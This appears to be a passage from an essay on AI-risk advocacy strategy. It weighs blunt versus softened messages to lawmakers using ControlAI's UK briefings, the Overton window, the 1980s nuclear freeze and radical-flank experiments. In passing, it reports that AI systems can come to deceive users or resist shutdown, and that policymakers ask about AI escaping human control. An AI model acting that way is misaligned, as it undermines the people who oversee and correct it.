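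Soares's evidence was mostly anecdotal. At one dinner he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official, and the boldest concern any of them raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start within three years. Soares and Yudkowsky also asked seven national security professionals to endorse their book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. But most of the elected officials and AI workers they approached declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. The endorsements show that some serious readers tolerate bluntness, but there was no test of a milder book to show whether they prefer it. Soares's friend found the endorsements surprising but still wasn't sure that SB 1047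 should have been blunter.

Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, argued that the obstacle is ignorance, not disbelief, because most lawmakers had never heard of superintelligence or extinction risk. He described four steps: get a politician's attention, inform him, persuade him, and give him something to do. In his experience, persuasion is the easiest, because people already care about staying alive. On this view, advocates who worry about the Overton window expect to be rejected but have never tested whether they would be. Alfour's "spectre" is the field's habit of finding respectable alternatives to telling people about the risk, such as technical research or campaigns about current harms.

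The claim about ignorance has decent support. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), found that British parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive its users or resist shutdown. *Best practices already exist*, another 2026 essay, criticizes officials in charge of AI who don't know what a jailbreak is (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). But a politician has to hear an argument before he can reject it, so widespread ignorance now doesn't mean that disbelief will be rare later. He may agree in the meeting and then change his mind after talking to an adviser who sides with LeCun.

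One reader of Alfour's post made a related objection, distinguishing "fake" political actions from "real" ones. The reader argued that information may be enough to get politicians to sign a vague statement, but that they have to accept the underlying view of the world to vote for a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money. Alfour answered that he wanted to lead politicians through a series of public actions, each harder than the last.

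### ControlAI's briefings of legislators

Alfour's main evidence comes from the results of ControlAI's lobbying, which he planned. The group's staff had no contacts in the UK Parliament when they began in late 2024, and they got meetings largely through cold emails. By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person. She asked each to support a short statement. It cites Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads on the risk of extinction, warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised. When ControlAI first showed the statement to some staffers and MPs, they all said nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it.

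By February 2026, 112 lawmakers had signed. lgonza and a co-author (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, put the number at 125 by 5 May, after more than 160 meetings. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Miotti, ControlAI's founder, later gave a figure above 130. ControlAI has also briefed the Prime Minister's office, and by July the former Labour MP Luciana Berger, now in the House of Lords, was leading its campaign, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

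The group has used the same method abroad. It had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea Miotti, 2026). ControlAI asks for more in Canada than it does in Britain. More than 30 Canadian MPs and senators supported negotiating an international ban on superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*.

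These counts refute the prediction that nobody would sign, but they don't show that a frank message works better than a milder one, because ControlAI gave everyone the frank one. A briefing on AI and national security that never mentioned extinction might have won 50 or 200 signatures in the same period. The conversion rate also covers only politicians who agreed to meet, and those who answer a cold email about superintelligence are probably more curious about the subject than those who delete the email.

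lgonza's comparison used eight other British campaigns. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year with roughly three people working on Parliament. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 a year, and the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the EU, gained 87 MPs in its first year. This is fairly good evidence that ControlAI recruits quickly. But the campaigns differed in their subjects, their decades and what they asked for, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of candour. The authors also belong to a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft, both of which they disclosed.

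Signing a statement also requires little commitment. A critic commenting on Alfour's post counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 signatories, and noted that 33 had signed a separate motion on AI that same month. He looked up five signatories and found only one who had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Others had talked about deepfakes or data centres, or had said nothing about AI that he could find. Alfour pointed to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026, but the critic replied that the Lords debate several subjects every working day.

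A stronger sign came in March, when 11 MPs sponsored an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it by early May. Other groups were also campaigning. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes how PauseAI proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, helped organise it, and sent every MP a memo beforehand. García Martínez herself gives some of the credit to the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress.

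A fair test would randomly assign politicians to a briefing that opens with extinction or one that opens with a milder danger, then ask all of them to sign the same statement. ControlAI might object, since García Martínez regards honesty as an obligation, but the milder briefing could still discuss extinction by the end. The test would need to be large. If ControlAI had split its 140 briefings evenly and about half of each group had signed, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 17 percentage points, so the test could have missed a substantial advantage for either version.

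### The case for selection

Even candid campaigners have to choose what to say in half an hour. The MPs whom García Martínez briefs have perhaps two to five staff and must deal with everything from local buses to national legislation. ControlAI wants a prohibition on superintelligence but asks only for "binding regulation" in its British statement. García Martínez writes that her conversations turned to prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the problem. Leaving prohibition out of the statement is not deceptive, because ControlAI states that aim on its own home page.

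ControlAI's earlier record is more debatable. In 2023 it sent a truck around Parliament Square. The truck played a video of Christiano and Altman talking about the risk of an AI catastrophe, and had a slogan on the back attacking responsible scaling. ControlAI's website did not say who was behind the campaign. After complaints, the site named Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture. Around the same time, Conjecture's leaders published an essay against concealment. One critic called ControlAI's campaign against deepfakes misleading because he thought it exaggerated the problem and cherry-picked statistics. He also guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. When a critic later accused ControlAI's leaders of deception more generally, Miotti replied with a list of their public statements about extinction going back to 2023.

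Advocates may also choose to state only part of their concern to protect their credibility. A legislator who would have supported a reporting law may stop listening if he first hears that AI will kill his children. One commenter on the Conjecture essay thought that climate scientists had helped by saying publicly that warming was a real risk, but that pressing them to endorse environmentalism or an end to economic growth had hurt the cause. By analogy, an AI researcher could state the danger openly and say nothing about halting AI development. The commenter offered no evidence about climate opinion, but he was right that a person can be candid about a risk without campaigning for a particular remedy.

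Advocates may also want to start from what their listeners already care about. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), by a technology founder new to AI safety, proposes starting with visible harms, partly because a British experiment comparing AI harms found that extinction was the least effective at moving people to act. A parent who worries about her son's chatbot companion might learn that developers can't make such systems reliably safe, and then see what this means for more powerful ones. The founder accepts that frank briefings worked on parliamentarians, and offers this advice for persuading the general public. It is a guess that the parent will go on to think about more powerful systems, and she may be satisfied once her son's chatbot has an age limit.

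A more ambitious argument for softening is that a weaker claim today will shift the Overton window, making it possible to state the real belief later. Another 2026 essay, *You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, rejects this. The plan requires a speaker to predict how her listeners will react, how opponents and journalists will use her words, and how everyone else will respond to them. The essay argues that almost nobody can do this, and that people who are afraid to speak can easily excuse themselves by saying "not yet", since no event can prove them wrong. Its main example is effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI safety. Many of its members avoided talking about extinction for years while they built up credibility. When the public became interested in AI almost overnight, for unrelated reasons, the movement's public statements were still weaker than its members'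 beliefs.

The essay concedes that the credibility probably helped, and that its own account is a story told in hindsight, the kind of reasoning it warns against. It also accepts that careful framing can work when the audience is well defined, the chain of effects is short and feedback comes quickly. A meeting with one legislator fits that description much better than a newspaper article. The essay is therefore least persuasive about private lobbying, where policy staff have the most reason to soften what they say.

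One critic of the essay doubted that outsiders can tell strategic speech from sincere speech. The essay had cited "defund the police" as a slogan that activists chose in order to move the Overton window. The critic disliked the slogan but replied that some of those activists may have meant exactly what they said, in which case a milder demand would have misrepresented them. Because people tend to call a message honest if they agree with it and a ploy if they don't, the critic preferred to argue about the policy itself. This is sensible advice for debates between strangers, but it doesn't help a speaker who knows what she believes decide whether to say it.

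### What a modest request tells a lawmaker

Bayes' rule makes Soares's point about "fishy" requests more precise. All the numbers in this example are invented. A lawmaker thinks there is a 30% chance that an adviser truly expects a catastrophe from AI. She then asks him for a small reporting law and nothing else. He supposes that a believer would make only a modest request with probability 0.2, since most believers would ask for more, and that a non-believer would do so with probability 0.7. His new credence that she is a believer is

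(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.06 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 11%.

The adviser has said nothing false, and the lawmaker has reasoned correctly. But if she does expect a catastrophe, her request has left him with a less accurate idea of her views than he had before they met. She could have predicted this, so by Alfour's definition she has lied to him, though most people would use a weaker word.

Now suppose she explains that the reporting law is merely what can pass this year. The lawmaker realises that believers often make small requests for practical reasons, and he raises the 0.2 to 0.6. His credence becomes

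(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.18 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 27%.

Her one-sentence explanation restores most of the confidence he lost when she made the modest request. It doesn't make him more confident than he was at the start, because a non-believer is still slightly more likely to make that request (a probability of 0.7, against 0.6 for a believer).

To raise his credence above 30%, she has to do something that believers do more often than non-believers, and she could do this by demanding a halt. If everyone who doesn't make a modest request demands a halt, then by the original figures 80% of believers and 30% of non-believers would demand one, and his credence would rise to about 53%. But she might then lose the reporting law.

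An advocate could also ask for a small law and say outright that she expects AI to kill everyone. Suppose a legislator starts with 30% credence that she believes this, and thinks 60% of believers would say it alongside a modest request but only 10% of non-believers would. His credence would then rise to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.07), or 72%. If he suspects that lobbyists exaggerate dangers to get meetings, the 10% should be higher, and her statement will be weaker evidence. It will be stronger evidence if she makes it in public, where she has a reputation to lose.

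The calculation covers only whether the adviser is sincere, and the lawmaker may decide that she is sincere but mistaken. Still, the calculation suggests that advocates of small laws can avoid much of the problem Soares describes without asking for larger ones. Soares himself allows for this when he suggests telling a senator what one believes, offering to discuss the reasons whenever he likes, and working together in the meantime where their interests overlap. ControlAI's British statement also mentions extinction and then asks for regulation that the government had already promised.

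Pairing a frank warning with a small request gives opponents an argument against the request. An adviser who says that a reporting law is only what can pass this year also tells the law's opponents that she will ask for more later. They can repeat this to lawmakers who would have accepted annual reports but do not want to move towards a halt. The drafters of SB 1047 could reasonably have kept quiet for that reason, even if Soares is right about how their silence looked.

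## Whether large demands make smaller ones more acceptable

The drafters of SB 1047 hoped that legislators who would reject a large request would accept a small one. Some campaigners hope instead that large demands will make smaller ones more acceptable, which they usually call moving the Overton window. If enough people demand a worldwide halt to AI, a law that only requires companies to report accidents may look like common sense.

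Joseph Overton worked at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the 1990s he ranked the possible policies on a subject, such as schooling, by how much control they gave the government. He observed that at any one time politicians could support only a narrow band of these policies without risk of losing office. He thought politicians mostly follow this band and seldom move it, so a think tank should persuade the public until policies that now look impossible become safe to vote for.

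Overton died in 2003, and his colleagues named the window after him. Political bloggers soon turned his description into a tactic of demanding something extreme so that what you really want seems moderate. Overton himself advised arguing for a policy in order to get that policy. MIRI's leaders are closer to his approach, because they want the halt they ask for. Any help their demand gives to passing a reporting law would be a by-product.

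### How a large demand could help

People who defend the tactic appeal to several psychological effects, which work differently and need different conditions. One is anchoring, in which people's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just heard, even an irrelevant one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the UN's members were African countries. The median guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Other researchers have repeated the finding many times, and opening offers affect prices in a similar way.

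An advocate could use anchoring when a bill contains a number. If she proposes that reporting duties begin at $50 million of annual revenue, legislators may settle on a lower threshold than if she had proposed $500 million. But anchoring may not work when she demands a halt to make a reporting law more acceptable, because the two are different kinds of policy. Legislators can also refuse to pass anything, whereas someone haggling over a car usually wants to buy one.

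Another effect is "door-in-the-face", in which someone makes a large request, gets a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to volunteer with young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. Everyone refused. The researchers then asked them to take some young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and half agreed, compared with 17% of students who had heard only the smaller request. When Genschow and colleagues repeated the experiment in Germany in 2021, about half agreed after the large request and about a third without it. Across many experiments, the average effect is roughly equivalent to raising agreement from 45% to 55%. A 2012 review by Feeley, Anker and Aloe found that the technique gets more people to say yes but has no reliable effect on whether they then do what they agreed to.

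The usual explanation is that the person asking seems to have made a concession, and the listener feels obliged to make one in return. This fits the finding that the technique works best when the same person makes both requests, one straight after the other. If MIRI asks a senator in March for a halt and Encode asks him in June for a reporting law, Encode has not conceded anything. ControlAI could make both requests itself, but in Britain it starts with the smaller one.

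The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a different process, the collapse of preference falsification, in which people who had hidden their views begin to state them. Suppose ten senators privately want to slow AI down. The boldest will say so once one other person has, the next once two people have, and so on, until the last, who needs ten. At first nobody speaks. If a respected outsider speaks, the boldest senator follows, then the next, and eventually all ten. But if the second senator had needed three people instead of two, only the outsider and the boldest senator would have spoken, even though everyone's private opinion of AI was the same. Kuran concluded that such collapses are very hard to predict.

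This process seems to fit AI politics best. Some members of Congress would praise Yudkowsky and Soares's book only in private, so there is at least some hidden agreement to reveal. But the process gives nobody a reason to exaggerate, because a demand prompts others to speak up only if they already secretly support it. Kuran and Sunstein also warned that once people copy one another's alarm, they can push governments into expensive rules against small risks.

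### The 2024 exchange

In 2024 a policy researcher who writes as tlevin argued that people working on AI policy relied too much on the image of the Overton window, the range of policies considered acceptable. The image makes it hard to imagine a proposal backfiring, since nobody who tries to open a window closes it by accident. But policymakers have very little time, and they judge a new proposal partly by whether its sponsors seem credible and whether other people agree. A radical proposal could therefore make its sponsors, their allies and their milder ideas look unreasonable. tlevin did not know of much systematic evidence either way and asked readers for some.

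tlevin thought that the most effective people in Washington look for small wins that are useful in themselves and bring the larger goal closer. Small laws can work like a ratchet, because they are hard to reverse and leave something to build on. tlevin's main example was President Biden's executive order, which required AI developers to report to the government. An office would now collect information about the most advanced models, officials would learn how to interpret it, and a later Congress could expand the office's powers without having to create it.

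Trump later rescinded the executive order, which weakens it as an example of a ratchet. But the policy was not fully reversed, because the government kept its AI Safety Institute under a new name and with a different emphasis. Executive orders are also easier to undo than statutes, so California's SB 53 may be a better test.

A commenter with long experience in Washington replied that Congress now passes few bills, and that those it does pass are either very large, such as Obamacare, or "must-pass" packages to which members attach many small proposals. The commenter took this to favour big requests. The very large bills do support that view, but the packages seem to favour tlevin's, because a modest provision is easier to attach to an aviation bill than a halt to AI would be.

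Akash, another policy researcher, wrote in a longer reply that it is more useful to ask what a particular listener would find helpful than how radical a request is. Akash had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers outside the AI safety world what annoyed them about meetings. They complained about visitors who wasted their time or did not understand which committee had to approve an idea. None complained that visitors' ideas were too radical, and many were curious about the strangest scenarios, including AI systems that escape human control.

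This is useful but imperfect evidence against the idea that officials recoil from anything unusual. Officials who think superintelligence is nonsense are less likely to meet someone who works on it, and those who do may be too polite to say that his ideas are the problem. Some may also describe an extreme proposal as "uninformed". tlevin made the related point that radical proposals are harder to explain and usually harder to carry out. Amending an existing export law takes one familiar procedure, while creating an agency to license AI training takes many unfamiliar ones, so a visitor who proposes the agency has more chances to look as if he doesn't know how government works.

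Akash and tlevin also disagreed about what successful lobbies do. Akash thought that many organisations get their influence from taking a hard line and sticking to it. tlevin pointed to the farm lobby, which makes friends with everybody and collects tens of billions of dollars in subsidies each year. Neither had a way to choose a fair sample of lobbies, as tlevin acknowledged. Farmers also want money for themselves, and legislators can give them slightly more each year, but it is less clear how legislators could grant a halt to AI development in small steps.

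The sharpest disagreement was over an article that Yudkowsky wrote for TIME in March 2023. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments. He wrote that countries should track the sale of AI chips and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. A reporter soon asked the White House press secretary about the article, and people in the room laughed. Few essays on AI safety had reached a White House press briefing, but the laughter was roughly the reaction tlevin feared.

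Akash thought that Yudkowsky's article had done good, as had the pause letter, the extinction statement, and Hinton's departure from Google. tlevin agreed about most of these but distinguished warnings from demands. Hinton had warned that AI was dangerous, whereas Yudkowsky had said that governments should be ready to bomb data centres. tlevin regularly heard people in policy mention "bombing datacenters". Sometimes this seemed to make a milder idea look reasonable, but sometimes people used it as evidence that the "doomers" were crazy, and often as evidence that they didn't understand politics. Another participant complained that Yudkowsky had talked about "nuking" data centres, though he had not proposed that. If people sympathetic to AI safety remember the article as more extreme than it was, legislators probably do too.

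These are a few people's memories of conversations in one city, and people remember a phrase about airstrikes more easily than a mild bill that passed without trouble. The next section discusses experiments on radical groups that have tested both of the reactions tlevin described.

### Small steps and short deadlines

tlevin thought that how soon superintelligence might arrive would matter to the choice only if people expected it within about three years. Even with five years left, advocates would be in a better position by 2029 if they had won a little in 2024 and a little more in 2026. An example with invented numbers shows why the deadline matters so much.

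Suppose a single campaign for a halt has a 2% chance of success. The alternative is to win a reporting law, then a licensing law, then a halt, and each step has a 40% chance once the previous one has succeeded. The chance of reaching the halt by steps is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4%.

At 6.4% against 2%, the three steps are more than three times as likely to work. But if each step takes two years and superintelligence arrives in three, only the first can happen in time, and the chance of a halt by this route is zero. Someone unsure about the deadline can multiply the 6.4% by the probability that there is time for all three steps. The result is higher than 2% only if that probability is above about 31%. Two campaigners could therefore agree completely about the politics in Washington and still choose differently because one believes Coxon's dates and the other doesn't.

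The calculation assigns no value to the reporting law itself. The steps look better if the law would catch some dangerous systems, and worse if it would persuade legislators that they had dealt with the problem. A movement can also try both routes at once. If the public demand for a halt doesn't affect the steps, the combined chance is about 8.3%. If the demand makes moderates look crazy and cuts the chance of each step from 40% to 30%, the combined chance falls to about 4.6%, which is worse than taking the steps alone. If it raises the chance of each step to 50%, the combined chance is about 14%. tlevin and Akash disagree largely about whether the demand would raise or lower the 40%, which nobody has measured.

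### What widened the range between 2023 and 2026

Campaigners can point to several things they did before the chief executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, but not all of these made a specific demand. The 2023 pause letter demanded a stop to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and no company stopped. The extinction statement said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

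If the letters changed what politicians could say, anchoring can hardly be the reason, because the extinction statement contained no large demand to compare with a smaller one. It showed that the people building AI shared the fear, which made it easier for others to admit to it. In 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* did present a large demand to readers who had never visited LessWrong. "Pacing the Frontier", the letter that AI company employees published in July 2026, had the same advantage as the extinction statement because its signatories worked in the industry. But it appeared the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, so we can't tell from the timing which had more effect.

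A growing number of members of Congress talked about losing control of AI while the United States and the EU retreated from earlier rules. Judging by the pace CeSIA measured, much of this talk must have come before July 2026, so the break-in can't explain all of it. Books, briefings and better AI systems could each explain some of it.

The best figures on events are PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups. They first appeared in the Guardian, which srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* credits, and Formosa Deportiva reprinted the report. If the break-in doubled sign-ups to about 100 a week, the earlier rate was about 50, and the week of Coxon's warning brought in nearly 14 times that. No one has published a comparable figure for a letter or book, so the number of volunteers the 2025 book brought in is unknown.

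PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the week of Coxon's warning, and these probably brought in some of the volunteers. Coxon chose to resign in public and to say that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade, so his resignation is evidence for the effect of candour by insiders as much as for the effect of bad news. The break-in is a better test of the effect of bad news, and it had a much smaller effect.

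Sign-ups measure how many people want to volunteer, and most voters never will. The range of acceptable policies can also widen for reasons that have little to do with extinction. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told the Guardian that handing out leaflets in Brixton, south London, had never been so easy, but the people who stopped to talk were worried about children's thinking skills and sloppy work at the office. Those who mentioned AI killing everyone were mostly young. A Scottish countryside charity's supporter list grew from 400 to 4,000 because of data centres.

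Campaigners against genetically modified crops had a similar experience in Europe. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* argues that a few trigger events changed public opinion quickly and were crucial to Europe's turn towards stricter rules. Part of the background was the British government's admission in 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. The beef had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but the admission destroyed trust in officials who said that food was safe. Such events help whoever is ready to explain them, and AI risk campaigners had spent about twenty years developing the ideas they used to explain the Hugging Face break-in. Without that explanation, many journalists would probably have treated the attack as an ordinary computer security failure.

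The effect was smaller on governments than on volunteers. A few weeks after Coxon resigned, President Trump said he wanted AI companies to "self-police", though some of them were asking for federal rules.

### The nuclear freeze, 1980 to 1984

The American campaign to freeze the nuclear arms race is probably the closest historical test of a large, simple demand. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) recommends it as a model for people who want to stop AI companies from replacing human workers. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, published a four-page proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

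Forsberg's demand was larger than those of most arms control campaigns, which opposed one weapon at a time. She thought the public avoided such campaigns because they involved technical arguments and asked only one side to give something up. Some peace groups already wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons unilaterally. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* recounts that Forsberg told them most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop. The freeze therefore covered more weapons than earlier proposals but required less trust. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) attributes its success to the simplicity of having both countries stop where they were and then reduce their weapons together.

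The campaign's organisers tried to make it look ordinary, turning down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and setting up their headquarters in St. Louis. In November 1980 the freeze won in 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on it. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, these included 30 of the 33 that voted for Ronald Reagan on the same day. In June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York. That autumn ten states voted on a freeze, and all but Arizona approved it. The vote covered about a third of the electorate and was then the largest referendum on one issue in American history.

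Reagan's officials helped the nuclear freeze campaign by talking about surviving a nuclear war. One told a journalist that the country could recover in two to four years and that everyone would make it if there were enough shovels to dig shelters. Polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour of a freeze and 20% against. Support looked thinner where opponents fought hard. In California, where the administration campaigned against the measure and the actor Charlton Heston appeared in advertisements opposing it, the freeze won by only 52% to 48%. Supporters spent about $2 million on advertising there, but one activist complained that the money had not built a network that could produce 100 letters, or twenty people to sit in a congressman's office.

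Congress offered the nuclear freeze campaign less than the campaign wanted. In December 1982 it refused Reagan the money to start building the MX, a missile with ten warheads. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the campaign with the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history, though they noted that Congress had only delayed the money. In May 1983 the House passed a non-binding freeze resolution that left the American and Soviet governments to decide when and how to freeze. A week later Congress authorised funds for the MX, and that autumn the Senate rejected the resolution.

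The White House took the campaign seriously and tried to co-opt it. Maar found a 1982 memo in which an aide argued that the administration would not win over much of the movement unless it adopted "freeze language". In April 1982, a month after two senators announced the freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He also claimed, without evidence, that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against missiles, which some of his allies valued partly because it would undercut the freeze campaign. This let Reagan promise an end to the nuclear threat without agreeing to a freeze. The Democrats put a freeze in their 1984 platform and lost heavily, and the movement faded.

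No government negotiated the freeze, but the superpowers instead agreed to remove their medium-range missiles from Europe, and later made deep cuts in long-range ones. Wittner counts this as a victory for the campaign. His best evidence is a remark Reagan made to his secretary of state, George Shultz, in the autumn of 1983. Reagan said if things got "hotter and hotter" and arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner adds that Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, met Western peace campaigners often and said that he had absorbed their demands.

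Maar's dissertation, *The Challenge of Peace*, claims less for the campaign, concluding that it failed in its main aims but forced Reagan to drop his hostile rhetoric and make serious proposals. Other historians, including J. Michael Hogan and Christian Peterson, have disputed its influence, and Paul Lettow credits Reagan's own long-standing hatred of nuclear weapons. According to ZNetwork, George Bush said that the military build-up had ended the Cold War, which would still be going on if the country had listened to the "freezers". At a Wilson Center event, a historian and a retired arms negotiator broadly accepted Wittner's thesis but disagreed with him on important points.

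The dates somewhat weaken Wittner's argument. Reagan proposed removing all medium-range missiles from Europe in November 1981, before the freeze had become a national movement. According to a History News Network article, pressure from West Germany, where protest was growing, had pushed him into talks that year. European protesters may therefore deserve more credit for the missile treaty than Forsberg. By the time Gorbachev was ready to sign it, the American campaign was well past its peak. But the White House memos are hard to explain if the campaign was unimportant. They support the narrower claim that it changed what Reagan said and made him more eager to be seen negotiating.

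The freeze also shows how campaigners can lose a specific demand when a leader adopts a grander one. Foreign Policy Association's *Reflections 30th anniversary June 12 peace rally* argues that Reagan sapped the movement's momentum by embracing disarmament, and that people then forgot about stopping production. It suggests that a global freeze might have kept India and Pakistan from getting nuclear weapons, though this is doubtful for India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974.

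This history supports the Overton window tactic less than it seems to. Smaller measures did follow a large demand, but the large demand was already popular. White House staff worried about losing Catholic voters, whose bishops had endorsed a freeze, and nothing in their memos suggests that the freeze had made arms talks seem mild by comparison. Forsberg's proposal was acceptable to most of the public, though not to most officials, whereas airstrikes on data centres were unacceptable to most people in both groups.

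A call for a worldwide slowdown has more in common with the freeze. It is easy to understand, it asks rivals to stop together, and people with different worries can support it. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* quotes a speaker at the London march in February 2026 who listed safety, labour, democracy and art among the marchers' concerns and said they had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down. But "slow down" is vaguer than the freeze's ban on testing, production and deployment, so a politician or chief executive can more easily endorse it without changing anything. Even with the more precise demand, members of Congress backed both the freeze and the MX missile within about a week. Forsberg's campaign also had time, as seven years passed between her proposal and the treaty on medium-range missiles.

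## How radical groups affect support for moderate ones

Psychologists call the two reactions to Yudkowsky's article that tlevin heard in Washington contrast and assimilation. Contrast makes a moderate group look milder next to a radical one, while assimilation makes it seem guilty by association. Suppose a voter reads that Stop AI has blocked an office door, and then that Encode wants a reporting law. If he compares the two groups, Encode will probably look sensible, but if he thinks of them both as "those AI people", he may turn against Encode because of a protest it had no part in.

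The radical flank effect is the net effect of a movement's more radical groups on support for its moderate ones. It is positive if that support rises and negative if it falls. A radical group can be very unpopular and still increase support for moderate groups, so public dislike of blockades doesn't show whether blockades help or harm the moderates.

### Donations to civil rights groups

The sociologist Haines writes in *Radical Flank Effects* that he was the first to study these effects systematically, in the American civil rights and Black Power movements. He examined donations to civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970, and found that moderate groups received more money as radical ones emerged. This went against a common view that militants had provoked a white backlash that hurt moderates too. Social Change Lab describes the increase as an influx of donations from white groups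 to organisations such as the NAACP, which had long worked for civil rights through the courts.

A reviewer in Southern Changes thought it unclear how Haines had chosen which organisations to include. That matters because Haines defines radicalism by how far outside audiences see a group's aims, language and methods as legitimate, so whether a group counts as radical depends on the audience. Social Change Lab's summary puts Martin Luther King's organisation among the more radical ones, which would surprise many people today. A climate campaigner from Singapore, commenting on the same summary, wrote that protesting alone in the street for 15 minutes would count as radical there.

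It is also hard to tell cause from consequence in this kind of history. A radical group may turn to drastic methods because a moderate rival is already winning the public's attention and money. Moderates may adopt more popular demands to distance themselves from the radicals, and gain support because of those demands. Or an outside event may help radicals and moderates alike. If donations to Encode rose in the autumn of 2026, a historian using Haines's method could not easily tell whether donors were reacting to Stop AI's arrests or to the Hugging Face break-in.

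### Radical tactics and radical demands

Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing at random who hears about a radical group. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments of this kind, with 2,772 people in total.

In one experiment, 1,116 people read about two invented animal rights groups. The first group's goals and tactics varied between participants. It wanted either better conditions on farms and less meat-eating, or an end to all use of animal products. Its members either held marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of the second group, which held peaceful demonstrations about the treatment of farm animals, and rated their support for it from 1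 to 7.

The other experiment had 1,656 participants and used climate groups. The moderate group lobbied governments, organised petitions and held peaceful demonstrations. The second group's demands and tactics varied. It wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

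Radical tactics by one group raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.31 to 73.15 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. To compare these figures, we can divide each rise by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers were spread:

(5.25 − 5.01) ÷ 1.70 ≈ 0.14

(73.15 − 69.31) ÷ 27.8 ≈ 0.14

The two effects are almost the same size. Each is roughly equivalent to raising a group's support from 50% to 56%, which is small but could matter to a campaign.

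The group that used radical tactics lost far more support than the moderate group gained. In the animal rights experiment, its support was 3.94 when it protested peacefully and 2.99 when it used radical tactics. The movement as a whole might still benefit if legislators deal only with the moderates, but the trade-off is bad for a radical group that wants people to join it.

Radical demands did even more harm to the group that made them, cutting its support from 4.46 to 2.53 in the same experiment. But they had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. The average for each combination is below, with an AI group that roughly fits it.

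| The other group's demands and tactics | Support for the moderate animal rights group (1 to 7) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) | Similar AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.44 | Encode |
| Moderate demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.52 | Pull the Plug |
| Radical demand, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.19 | PauseAI |
| Radical demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.80 | Stop AI |

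The moderate group did best alongside a group with a moderate demand and radical tactics. Alongside a lawful group with a radical demand, like PauseAI, it scored higher than it did alongside another moderate group, by 0.22 points in one experiment and 1.75 in the other. If the four sets of participants were about equal in size, the margins of error on those differences were about 0.28 and 3.8 points, so the gains could easily be due to chance. But the results are also consistent with a lawful group with a radical demand helping moderates about as much as radical tactics do.

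Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics matter more than demands because people judge groups more by what they do than by what they say, and because groups word their demands carefully to make a good impression. A simpler possibility is that the radical demands they tested were not radical enough. In the climate experiment, participants rated the stone-throwers' tactics 46 points more radical than the marchers', but the one-year deadline only 26 points more radical than the 15-year one. A demand that seemed as extreme as throwing stones might have had a larger effect on support for the moderate group, in either direction.

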